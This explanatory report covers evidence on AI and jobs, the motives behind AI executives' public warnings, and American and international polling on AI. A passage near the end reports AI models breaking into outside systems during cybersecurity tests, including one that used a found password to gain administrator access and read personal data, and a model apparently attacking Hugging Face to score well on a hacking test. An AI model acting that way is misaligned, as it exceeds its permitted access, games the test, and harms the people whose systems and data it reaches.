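Companies explicitly linked few job cuts to AI in the first nine months of 2025. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which tracks layoff announcements, counted 17,375, according to Axios. By comparison, American employers lay off more than 1.5 million people in an ordinary month.

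Even an honest layoff announcement is weak evidence of AI's effect on jobs. It gives the number of jobs a company plans to cut, but usually not how many it will add elsewhere or how many it would have cut without AI. Announcements can also make AI's effect look too small. If an accounting firm uses AI and hires five graduates instead of ten, it has no layoffs to announce. The payroll study suggests that most of the damage to young workers comes from this kind of reduced hiring.

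Surveys of workers have the same weakness. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) cites a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026, in which about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023 and about 9% said AI had helped them get a promotion or other advancement. If that held for the whole American workforce, 3% would be about five million people. But workers often don't know why they lost a job, and they can't report missing out on jobs that employers never advertised.

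### What economists expect

Job figures up to mid-2026 are weak evidence of what more capable AI would do. They measure the effect of the systems companies had by then, which many firms had barely begun to use. They also come from a period when AI automated parts of jobs, which is a poor guide to what would happen if it could do whole jobs.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, from March 2026, compared forecasts from academic economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the American public. The median person in every group expected much better AI by 2030, but economic growth of only 2.5% a year and a small fall in labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. An ageing population would cause a fall of about that size anyway.

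According to Futurism's *Cloudy Forecast*, the economists gave a 47% chance to moderate AI progress by 2030, with AI able to complete complex projects under human oversight. They gave a 14% chance to rapid progress, with AI able to do years of research in days and act as independently as a chief executive. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) lists what they expected for the United States if progress is rapid.

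| If AI progress is rapid | 2025 | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth per year | 2.4% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Labour force participation | 62.6% | 59% | 55% |
| Unemployment rate | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Share of wealth held by the richest 10% | 71.2% | 75% | 80% |

Together, the participation and unemployment figures imply that the share of adults with a job would fall from about 60% to 52% by 2050, partly because the population is ageing. That would be a very large change, but most people who wanted work would still have it.

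The economists made these forecasts between October 2025 and the end of February 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, so they hadn't seen the AI systems that companies released later in 2026. They might now put the chance of rapid progress above 14%.

Amodei has warned of 10–20% unemployment by 2030, far above the 6% that economists expect even with rapid AI progress. The gap is a little smaller than it looks, because people who lose their jobs to AI and stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed.

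## Why do people who build AI also warn about it?

In *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, the blogger Noah Smith (2026) compared the AI industry to a door-to-door salesman with a cursed microwave. The microwave cooks perfectly, but it paralyses everyone in the house and has a 2 to 25% chance of destroying humanity. The two percentages come from company heads Altman, who once put the risk of extinction at about 2%, and Amodei, who has given a 25% chance that things go very badly.

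Ordinary salesmen don't warn people about their own products, and people have offered six main explanations for why AI developers do. These explanations can overlap, because someone can believe a warning and also notice that it attracts investors.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Sincere belief that AI is coming anyway and careful people should build it | Speakers held the view before they had a company, and accept some costs for it |
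| Early access to new models | Insiders worry more than outsiders, and the public later sees what worried them |
| Marketing | Warnings come mostly from sellers and get louder when they need money |
| Influence over regulation | Companies that warn also support binding rules, especially rules that hurt smaller rivals |
| Rivalry between companies | Each company picks a message that sets it apart from the other |
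| Media selection | Full statements are milder than the parts that spread |

### "If we don't build it, someone else will"

Smith thinks most people at the leading companies are sincerely afraid, but carry on because they expect someone less careful to build superintelligence if they stop. The builders they fear most are Musk and the Chinese Communist Party. An Anthropic spokesperson was more optimistic, telling Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the company wanted a "race to the top on safety", in which AI companies compete to be careful.

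Smith also mentions a more personal reason, the hope of living much longer. Amodei has written that AI might double the human lifespan, after which many people alive today might live as long as they want. Someone who otherwise expects to die within a few decades might accept a 25% risk of dying sooner for a chance at that. Smith considers this a minor motive, since most founders care about other people too.

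The main argument works only if the careful company doesn't make the race more dangerous by joining it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careless company would build superintelligence with a 20% chance of catastrophe and a careful one with a 10% chance. If the careful company joins and has an even chance of winning, the overall risk falls to 15%. But an extra competitor may make both companies hurry. If hurrying raises each risk by half, to 30% and 15%, the overall risk is 22.5%, which is higher than the 20% risk if the careful company had stayed out.

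Some people in AI safety think this has happened. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". More than 100 protesters, including Coxon, gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

The founders' sincerity is easier to check than their argument, because several of them were worried before they had anything to sell. Altman called superhuman AI a grave threat to humanity almost a year before OpenAI was formally founded. A few months later, as he was co-founding it, he said that AI would most likely end the world but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". According to The Obsolete Newsletter, Mark Zuckerberg met Musk in 2014 to ask him to tone down his warnings, nine years before Musk started an AI company of his own.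 Anthropic's founders left OpenAI largely because they thought its leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough. One of them, the former technology journalist Jack Clark, writes in *Import AI 431* (Clark, 2025) that he followed the field for years before joining it, though that doesn't necessarily mean he feared AI then.

This history is good evidence that the worry was sincere at first. It is weaker evidence that Altman's later statements were sincere. Even in 2015 the warning was of some use to him, because he was recruiting people and raising money for a laboratory that promised safe AI.

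Giving up money is another sign of sincerity. Coxon gave up Anthropic shares when he left. The company refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using its technology. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company expects the dispute to put off some customers. Anthropic is therefore willing to lose business over some principles, but the dispute was about surveillance and weapons, so it doesn't show how much the company would give up to reduce the risk of extinction.

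### When a warning sounds like a threat

Smith explained on Noahpinion why sincere warnings may not help. If AI progress is inevitable, Amodei's forecast of mass job loss is a public service because it gives governments time to strengthen the welfare state. But Smith suspects that most people think society chooses whether to develop AI. They hear Amodei say that he and his colleagues are working hard to put them out of work for good, so they think "he's making a threat".

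People who think AI development is inevitable reply that keeping quiet would be worse. If Amodei closed his company, they argue, others would still build the technology, and the public would lose a warning.

Both sides confuse what one company can achieve alone with what all the companies could achieve by agreement. A fisherman might warn that the fleet is about to empty the bay and still go out every morning, because staying at home would save almost no fish. He is right about his own boat, but the fleet could still agree on a limit. Anthropic takes roughly this position in its *S-1*, the document a company must file in the United States before it first sells shares to the public. According to Mowshowitz's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the company will let outside evaluators work inside it, but will adopt the rest of Amodei's proposals for slowing down only if the whole industry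 does.

That makes the pace of AI a choice, though a hard one to make collectively. Smith thinks a voluntary pause is impossible to coordinate and could find only one real precedent, a halt to some bird flu research in the early 2010s. But biologists also paused certain genetic engineering experiments in 1974 until they had agreed on safety rules. Both cases involved far fewer people and far less money than AI does. However, governments can impose limits that companies won't agree to voluntarily.

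The American public is suspicious of AI companies. In May 2026 CBS News and YouGov asked 2,064 US adults why these companies encourage people to use AI. Large majorities thought the companies wanted to gain more power and to replace human workers. Smaller majorities also accepted kinder motives, such as advancing science and medicine and making everyday tasks simpler. The pollsters didn't ask why companies issue warnings, so we can't tell from the results how many Americans see those warnings as marketing. But someone who believes a company wants to replace workers will probably take its forecast of job losses as a statement of what it plans to do. Two-thirds of respondents also doubted that government policy would make sure people use AI appropriately, which makes it harder to reassure them by calling for regulation.

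### What insiders have seen

Axios points out that AI companies work with new models weeks before the public sees them, and have early results from future models months ahead. An engineer who watches unreleased systems all day may honestly reach different conclusions about AI than an office manager who uses it to tidy up emails.

This explanation works best for warnings about specific abilities. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, it said the model was so good at finding flaws in software that it could lead to a "reckoning" in cybersecurity. Outsiders can test a claim like this once they get access to the model.

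Inside knowledge explains the warnings about extinction less well. Hubinger, who put the risk at over 10%, considered existing models fairly safe and was worried about systems nobody had built yet, so he wasn't reporting something he had seen. Yudkowsky doesn't have access to the companies' models, but he is more pessimistic than the people who run the companies. Smith cites a 2023 survey of 800 published AI researchers in which about a third put the chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome at 10% or more, and many of them had no privileged access either. Huang, who is as close to the industry as anyone, calls the idea nonsense.

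Marks says that senior Anthropic employees tend to be more concerned. Their presumably greater access could explain this, but many of them may already have been worried when they arrived, since most of the company's early employees came from the AI safety community, according to Nolan.

### Fear as advertising

The historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word *criti-hype* in 2021 for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. Such a critic accepts a company's inflated claims about its product, then warns of the terrible things it will do, which makes it sound even more powerful. Vinsel was mainly attacking academics and journalists. He later complained, according to Critical Studies of Education & Technology's *Start Where the Pain Is*, that critical scholars prefer studying the latest hyped technology to things that already hurt people. Heads of AI companies who warn about their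 own products provide both the hype and the criticism.

Serazio, a professor of communication, makes the strongest case that warnings help sell AI. He argues that the companies need to justify enormous investments, and that a technology powerful enough to end civilisation sounds capable of handling work emails. He doesn't claim that anyone is lying, since a warning can advertise a product whether or not the speaker intends it to. Cal Newport was blunter in a June 2026 op-ed. He treated an Anthropic report on AI that might design its own successor as an example of scare marketing, according to West Coast Stat Views' *Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel* (2026).

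Critics make the same accusation about warnings of job loss. *The billion-dollar justification* (Stout, 2026) argued that AI giants need people to fear for their jobs. David George, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, called the job apocalypse "unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history" (Fortune, 2026). Neither critic is neutral, since Stout runs a smaller AI company and George's firm invests in AI and would prefer the public to view it more favorably.

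Customers don't seem to be the audience for such marketing. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as efficiency and empowering entrepreneurs, so advertisers apparently don't expect fear to sell subscriptions. Fear may even put people off. Maney (2026), in *Sam Altman, Jensen Huang and the other AI kingpins only have themselves*, blames the industry's threats for the slow adoption that Altman has complained about.

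Investors might be a better audience for these warnings. In *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (Peck, 2026), Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence said that existential risk, if it matters to them at all, helps the companies, because businesses and governments would have to buy AI to defend themselves against AI. He also thought the attention was useful before a share sale. But Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, said "No" when Peck asked whether investors cared about an AI apocalypse. The investor Paul Kedrosky said that some of his colleagues expected the warnings to backfire by leading the White House to take a stake in the company and dilute theirs.

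Most leaders of the largest technology companies play down the idea of AI doom, which they presumably wouldn't do if it were a reliable way to sell AI. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018, and Zuckerberg has dismissed such fears since at least 2016. The marketing explanation is plausible for the early years of OpenAI and Anthropic, which, unlike Amazon, needed attention to persuade investors and engineers that they were working on something historic. But by the end of 2024, as the Obsolete Newsletter noted, neither company needed doomsday fears to attract anyone.

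Private conversations would be a good test of whether the warnings are sincere, because someone exaggerating for publicity has no reason to do it among friends. An employee at one of the leading companies told the Obsolete Newsletter that they had discussed the subject privately with nearly everyone relevant and that it was "usually" a "genuine concern". Coxon went further, saying that executives sound more frightened in private. Outsiders can't verify either account, but if the warnings were a publicity stunt, one would expect the opposite.

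### As the share sales approached

Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* that, within the same two weeks, Anthropic and OpenAI both called for a global slowdown in the most advanced AI, released new flagship models and filed to sell shares. The calls to slow down grew louder in September. Anthropic published its S-1 on October 26, and its shares began trading on November 19.

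Although the timing looks suspicious, Altman and Amodei's two warnings changed in opposite directions. Both began to sound more hopeful about jobs in May, and by September both sounded more alarmed about losing control of AI. Both changes could be marketing, the first to reassure investors and the second to boast to them, but that explanation fits softer and louder warnings equally well, so the changes do little to test it. Sincere speakers could have changed in the same way, since the job figures were milder than they had feared and the models were getting more capable. Altman's earlier remarks also fit the marketing explanation poorly. In November 2023, when OpenAI was growing fast, he said he didn't think everyone would go extinct and that "it's going to be great".

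Anthropic's S-1 should be more revealing than a speech. The State of AI argues that talk of existential risk had few drawbacks for Anthropic for five years and helped it stand out, whereas a company is legally liable for what it tells investors. In the filing, Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, the filing's section on risks is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's.

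Both facts are weaker evidence than they seem. Much of the section covers ordinary matters such as computing contracts, and Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, wrote 50,400 words in its own section. Lawyers also have good reason to list every danger they can think of, because shareholders find it harder to sue over a disclosed risk. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had mentioned existential risk only briefly and had played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, to sound like a normal company. If he is right, Anthropic toned down its warning for the investors it was supposedly trying to impress.

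According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by its seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders. The charter also requires Anthropic to balance shareholders' financial interests with a public purpose, the responsible development of AI. The founders therefore have unusual freedom to give up profit for safety, and Anthropic can't easily blame other shareholders for what it does next. How the founders use that freedom will be better evidence of their beliefs than anything they wrote in the filing.

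Anthropic still sold 980 million shares at $83 each, and the price closed 17% higher on the first day, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). Investors may have cared mostly about revenue, which Singh had described as the focus in September, so the sale doesn't show that the danger attracted them.

### Rules and rivals

Some people also suspect that companies warn about AI to get rules that protect them from competition. A licence that costs $50 million would be a nuisance for Anthropic but would put a start-up with five employees out of business. The AI scientist Yann LeCun is among the best-known people to accuse the industry of spreading fear for this reason, and Senator Ted Cruz and JD Vance have made versions of the argument.

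When California came close to passing a binding AI safety law in 2024, however, Google, OpenAI and Meta all fought it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The companies' opposition is good evidence that they didn't want regulation of every kind, but it isn't decisive, because the bill applied mainly to the most expensive models and would have burdened big companies more than their small competitors. Anthropic has spent money lobbying for more government control of AI, which fits the suspicion better. But a frightened company would do the same, and Smith notes that the founders who worry most about extinction have generally pushed hardest for a slowdown.

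Some critics claim instead that warnings about the distant future help companies delay regulation of their current products. A company might want regulation or want to avoid it, but a critic who attributes every warning to one of these motives leaves no way for a warning to count as honest.

Rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic probably explains some of the difference in tone. Smith noticed that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue and valuation by the spring of 2026, just as Altman began to present AI as a tool that helps workers. OpenAI could appear as the friendly alternative to a company that wants to replace workers. Anthropic has a reason to stress danger because it has always presented itself as the responsible lab.

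But Altman was already saying in 2024 that people would never run out of things to do, so competition may have changed his emphasis more than his opinion. The rivals moved closer together on extinction in September, when Altman and Musk echoed Amodei's call to slow down. Competition is a better explanation of why they keep building. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it succeeded in using AI to build better AI.

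### What the media pass on

The public also hears only some of what these people say. New Lines Magazine's 2023 article *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* cites a Reuters Institute study which found that more than half of British press articles about AI focused on new industry products and 12% mentioned Musk. Famous businessmen evidently get a lot of coverage for their products and predictions. The magazine suggests that Musk's warnings helped keep his name in the press, but allows that he might believe them.

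People tend to leave out qualifications when they repeat a claim, as they did with Hubinger's remark about existing models and Altman's about the remaining risk to jobs. This can happen without journalists. Coxon's post, for example, spread mostly on X.

Selective coverage can make the speakers seem more extreme and contradictory than they are, but it can't explain why they say alarming things. Amodei, for example, published his forecasts in his own essays.

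### Does the motive matter?

A roofer who says that a roof is about to leak may be right, even though he wants the job of repairing it. If he says this about every roof he sees, the homeowner learns nothing from his warning. She should check the roof herself or ask someone who doesn't repair roofs, rather than conclude that it is sound.

Many people who don't sell AI have given similar warnings. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, stayed out of the big technology companies and became a leading voice on extinction risk. Hinton left Google before he spoke out. They can't be advertising a product, though they may still be wrong. Newport doesn't sell AI either, but he thinks superintelligence is a fairy tale.

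One way to check these warnings is to look at what the systems have done. Anthropic disclosed in its S-1 that four of its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, Mills reports. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed settings and read someone's personal information. The company found no evidence that the models had pursued goals of their own. Newport attributes OpenAI's similar attack on Hugging Face to a reckless rush to do well on a hacking test. *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Sean O'Kane, an editor at the technology site TechCrunch, said such incidents don't look like planned publicity but suggest that some companies don't fully understand how their models behave.

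## What does the public expect AI to do to jobs and society?

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in their country, and more Americans think it will harm society than help it. People in much of Asia are more hopeful. Several American pollsters have repeated the same questions, so it is fairly easy to see when opinion changed. The size of the worried majority is harder to measure because it depends a good deal on which answers a pollster offers.

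### What Americans tell pollsters

The longest series comes from the Pew Research Center (2026), a nonpartisan research organisation in Washington. It asks people whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, reported that 52% of the 3,488 adults surveyed between June 22 and 28, 2026 were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. In November 2021, 37% were more concerned than excited.

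Almost all of that rise came between December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and the summer of 2023. The figure has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Pew's 2021 question explained that AI programs learn tasks humans typically do, and later surveys dropped that explanation. The change in wording can't account for the rise, because the first survey with the new wording, in December 2022, gave almost the same result (38%) as the old one.

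The question measures how people feel about AI but not why. Someone who is more concerned than excited may be thinking of extinction, a faked video of a relative or a higher electricity bill.

Pew asks more specifically whether AI will lead to more jobs, fewer jobs or not much difference in the United States over the next 20 years. People can also answer "not sure". In June 2026, 71% said fewer jobs, up from 64% in August 2024. Only 5% said more jobs, the same as in 2024.

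*Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports on a yearly survey by Gallup and Bentley University. In the 2026 survey, 79% of respondents expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years. When asked whether AI does more harm or more good, 39% said more harm, 9% said more good, and 52% said equal amounts of each.

Quinnipiac University polled 1,397 adults by telephone between March 19 and 23 for *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Seventy percent thought advances in AI would reduce the number of job opportunities for people. The question did not specify a time frame.

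The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked adults whether AI's effect on the country over the next ten years will be positive, negative or equally both. It surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March and 1,320 in June and July (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

| Pollster | Answer | Earlier surveys | Latest survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited | 37% (2021), 52% (2023), 50% (2025) | 52% (June 2026) |
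| Pew Research Center | Fewer jobs within 20 years | 64% (2024) | 71% (June 2026) |
| Gallup | Fewer jobs within 10 years | 73% (2025) | 79% (2026) |
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) |
| Quinnipiac University | Fewer job opportunities | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) |
| Quinnipiac University | More harm than good in people's daily lives | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) |
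| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Negative effect on the US within 10 years | 42% (February–March 2026) | 39% (June–July 2026) |

Whether Americans have recently turned against AI depends on the year used for comparison. Gallup's 39% is clearly higher than in 2025 but no higher than in 2023, and Pew's measure of concern has been flat for three years. The evidence on jobs is more consistent, as all three pollsters that repeated a question about the number of jobs found that more people now expect losses.

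The small drop in the Annenberg figures could easily be chance. Most of the same people took part both times, and when the researchers compared 1,241 people's answers with their earlier ones, they found no significant change either. But opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61% in the same few months, so views on local data centres can change quickly while general expectations of AI stay the same.

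Annenberg also asked about 13 areas of life, some in the spring and some in the summer. Medical research was the only one in which more people expected AI to do good (57%) than harm (16%). For employment, 12% expected a positive effect and 58% a negative one. Privacy had the worst result, with 6% positive and 69% negative. The promise that AI will help cure diseases has therefore reached many Americans, or at least they find it believable, but it hasn't made them optimistic about the other areas.

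Most Americans doubt that AI will bring abundance for everyone. In an Economist/YouGov poll in May 2026, 64% thought AI was unlikely to create economic gains that benefit everyone. About half (51%) were pessimistic about AI's long-term effect on society, and 25% were optimistic. People who expected shared gains were mostly optimistic, while those who didn't were mostly pessimistic. This is consistent with people caring about who gets the money, but people who already like AI may also be more willing to believe that everyone will gain from it.

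Most of these surveys came before the alarm that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation in September. In October, Axios and the polling company CivicScience surveyed more than 7,300 American adults and scored their feelings about AI at 42 out of 100, on the negative side of the scale. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that people expected AI to grow the economy but not add jobs. In Annenberg's spring survey, by contrast, twice as many people said AI would be bad for "the economy" as said it would be good. The two results can be consistent, since someone who expects high growth and few jobs may well call that a bad economy.

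### Why 71% and 79% can both be right

Pew and Gallup may be measuring much the same opinion even though they report different shares of Americans expecting job losses. Pew lets people say they aren't sure, and 14% did. Of those who gave an opinion, 83% expected fewer jobs (71 out of 86). Gallup's answers on harm and good add up to 100% with nobody unsure, so it probably doesn't offer that option on jobs either. Someone with only a vague feeling that AI is bad for employment would then have to choose a side in Gallup's survey but could say they weren't sure in Pew's.

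The different time periods probably don't explain the gap. AI would have longer to replace workers in Pew's 20 years than in Gallup's ten, so Pew's figure should be higher, unless people think the jobs will disappear and later come back. The two organisations also survey different panels, and any sample is a little off. Pew reports a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points, so chance in its own sample could explain only a small part of the eight-point difference.

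A *wording effect* is a difference in answers caused by the phrasing of a question or its options, and some are much larger than this one. In Gallup's poll, 9% of Americans said that AI does more good than harm, while 34% told Quinnipiac that it would. The main reason is probably that Quinnipiac offers no middle answer. A teacher who finds AI useful for planning lessons but hates marking essays written by it can tell Gallup that the good and the harm are equal, but with Quinnipiac she has to pick one or decline to answer. The gap may also be partly because Quinnipiac asks about people's day-to-day lives and Gallup asks about society.

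Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys to see whether how the question is asked changes the overall result. When a survey offers a middle answer, many people choose it and fewer report a positive view. But in all five surveys, more people were negative about AI than positive, so the direction of American opinion is well established. A headline that only one American in ten likes AI is much less reliable, because a pollster who asked differently could have found one in three.

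### Why young adults have soured

Concern about AI has risen fastest among adults under 30 in Pew's surveys, though the oldest adults are still slightly more concerned. In 2021, adults under 30 were the least worried age group, with 31% more concerned than excited, compared with 43% of people aged 65 and over. By June 2026 the figures were 55% and 59%. Older people's concern jumped in 2023 and then levelled off, and among those aged 50 to 64 it has since fallen from 59% to 47%. Young people's concern rose by 16 points between 2024 and 2026.

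Some of the change comes from people entering and leaving the age group. A 20-year-old who answered in 2026 was 15 in 2021, too young to take part, and many of the young adults who answered in 2021 are now over 30.

Gallup found the same trend. The share of adults under 30 who think AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. The share with no trust at all in businesses to use AI responsibly went from 29% to 41% in one year.

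Adults under 30 are also the most likely to use chatbots. Two-thirds of them do, compared with 23% of those 65 and over, according to a Pew survey of 5,119 adults from February 2026 (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*). People aged 30 to 49 are about as likely as those under 30 to use chatbots every day. This pattern could suggest that using AI makes people more negative about it.

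The Annenberg figures suggest that using AI doesn't reliably turn people against it. Among people who had used AI many times or almost daily in the past month, 29% expected it to be bad for the country, compared with 54% of those who hadn't used it at all. This doesn't show that using AI makes people like it, since those who dislike it presumably stay away.

People's expectations about AI's effect on jobs are almost the same however much they use it. About 57% of heavy users expected AI to have a negative effect on employment, compared with 59% of light users and 58% of non-users. An accountant may enjoy having AI prepare her spreadsheets and still notice that her firm used to pay a junior employee to prepare them.

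Worry about work probably explains much of young people's rising concern about AI. The share of adults under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73% in two years in Pew's survey, and from 62% to 75% in one year in Gallup's. In Quinnipiac's poll, 81% of people born between 1997 and 2008 gave the same answer, the highest share of any generation. The evidence of harm is also strongest for young adults, and the employment shortfall in the Stanford payroll study grew while their concern about AI was rising. That timing is consistent with young people worrying because they can't find work, but they may instead be worried because they keep reading that they won't find any.

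Concern about jobs can't fully explain young adults' pessimism, because they are also gloomier than older people about effects of AI that have little to do with employment. In the summer Annenberg survey, 67% of young adults expected AI to harm the environment, compared with 35% of people 65 and over, and 51% expected it to harm education, compared with 29%.

Some people also think AI is bad for them personally. A fifth of all adults under 30 told Pew that chatbots hurt their creativity. A third of that age group doesn't use chatbots, so the share among users is about three in ten. Among users aged 65 and over, it was roughly one in ten.

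Part of the age gap reflects uncertainty among older people rather than hope. In February, 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society over 20 years, compared with 35% of those 65 and over. But 21% of the older group were unsure, compared with 8% of the younger group. Leaving out everyone who was unsure shrinks the gap from 13 points to about eight.

The YouGov poll also found that young adults were especially worried about jobs, and 60% were at least somewhat worried that AI would replace work they or their families depend on. Yet 45% of young adults thought AI would probably create gains for everyone, and 33% were optimistic about its long-term effect on society, more than in any other age group. By contrast, only 14% of young adults in Pew's February survey expected AI to have a positive effect on society.

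Pew offered "equally positive and negative" as an answer, which may explain some of the difference. Sampling may also contribute, because Pew recruits its panel at random while YouGov's respondents sign up to answer polls for money, and young people who sign up may be unusually comfortable with technology. Pew's figures are probably more reliable, especially since Gallup and Annenberg also found young adults to be the most negative. Even in YouGov's poll, pessimists clearly outnumbered optimists among the young.

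### Men and women, Republicans and Democrats

American women are now almost as likely as men to use chatbots, but they are less optimistic about AI's effect on society. In February 2026, 47% of women and 50% of men used chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026). Two years earlier, men had been 11 points ahead. Women were half as likely as men to expect AI to have a positive effect on society (11% against 22%). The gap was smaller among those who expected a negative effect (43% of women against 36% of men).

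Men may be more optimistic about AI because they get more out of the tools, or think they do. In the same survey, 35% of men but only 25% of women said that chatbots helped their productivity. Men also reported having heard more about AI, but this is a less likely reason for their optimism, because young adults have heard far more about chatbots than older people and are more negative.

Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats, but by June 2025 the parties were level, with 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats more concerned than excited, according to Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). Other surveys from 2026 suggest that Democrats have since become more worried than Republicans. Quinnipiac found that 49% of Democrats were very concerned about AI, compared with 28% of Republicans. In the summer Annenberg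 survey, 66% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative effect on jobs.

Democrats are now more likely than Republicans to distrust the government to regulate AI, a reversal from 2024, and the most plausible cause is the change of president. In 2024, under Joe Biden, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reported that by February 2026, under Donald Trump, the figures were 61% and 74%. The parties also split over whether companies would develop AI responsibly, which they had agreed about two years earlier. Many people's view of AI seems to depend partly on who they think is in charge of it.

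Even so, the parties differ less about AI than about many other subjects. In both parties, more people expect AI to be bad for the country than good for it.

### The public and AI experts

AI experts are much more hopeful about AI than the public. The best-known comparison comes from two Pew surveys conducted in 2024 and published together in April 2025. One covered 5,410 American adults, and the other covered 1,013 AI experts, whom Pew found among authors and speakers at AI conferences. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of data from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, compares the results. It shows that 73% of the experts but only 23% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs over the following 20 years. The figures were 84% and 44% for medical care, and 69% and 21% for the economy.

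The gap between the experts and the public was smaller on the number of jobs. 39% of the experts and 64% of the public expected fewer jobs, while 19% of the experts and 5% of the public expected more. The experts were still about twice as likely to predict losses as gains. An expert can, without contradiction, expect AI to improve radiologists' work and to reduce the number of radiologists hospitals need.

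The experts and the public mostly agreed about which jobs were in danger. In both groups, 73% expected AI to lead to fewer cashiers. But 62% of the experts expected it to lead to fewer truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public. The experts may have been thinking of self-driving vehicles, which few Americans had ridden in at the time.

The American public is more pessimistic than experts about AI's effect on employment, even though it expects AI to be less widely used. The Forecasting Research Institute put 68 questions about AI's future to its expert panel and to members of the public, and the experts generally predicted faster progress. The typical expert thought AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the typical member of the public thought 10%. One explanation for the public's pessimism is that people distrust those who will decide how to use AI, and an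 employer who wants to cut staff needs only a system that is good enough to do the work.

The experts may be wrong about jobs. They knew how the technology worked, but most weren't labour economists, and many earned their living from AI. They also answered in 2024, before companies released the AI agents of 2025 and 2026, so they may think differently now.

### Outside the United States

Americans are more concerned about AI than people in many of the 24 other countries where Pew asked about concern and excitement in 2025, according to *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026).

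In a 21-country survey by the polling company Ipsos (2026), half the respondents thought AI at work would create jobs and ultimately help workers, and half thought it would eliminate jobs and ultimately hurt them. Google, which sells AI, paid for the survey. The question offered no middle answer, so the results look more optimistic than Pew's would.

Expectations about jobs differ widely between countries. Stanford HAI reports that more than 60% of respondents in Nigeria, Japan, Mexico, the United Arab Emirates, South Korea and India expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminates. In the United States and Canada, about two-thirds expected the opposite.

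Ipsos also runs a broader yearly survey, which covered 23,216 adults in 30 countries in March and April 2025. On average, 59% agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55% a year earlier, although 52% said such products made them nervous. Europeans were more doubtful than people in much of Asia and Latin America, but between 2022 and 2025 the share who saw more benefits than drawbacks rose by 12 points in Germany, 10 in France and 5 in Britain.

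Enthusiasm also varies within Asia. People in China, Indonesia, Thailand and Singapore were among the most hopeful about AI's effect on jobs. But in India, the share of people who said AI makes them nervous rose by 14 percentage points in a year, more than anywhere else in the survey.

Rising incomes may partly explain the optimism. A 50-year-old in China has seen mobile phones, online shopping and high-speed trains arrive while most people around her were getting richer, so she has some reason to expect the same of AI. A 50-year-old in an American factory town may associate new machines with the year the plant closed. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* offers some support for this idea, since it links excitement about AI to countries' economic outlooks. But people in a generally optimistic country might be positive about both AI and the economy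 without one causing the other. Japan doesn't fit the explanation well, because its wages barely grew for three decades and its people still expect AI to create jobs. Perhaps a shrinking population and a shortage of workers make them worry less about machines taking jobs.

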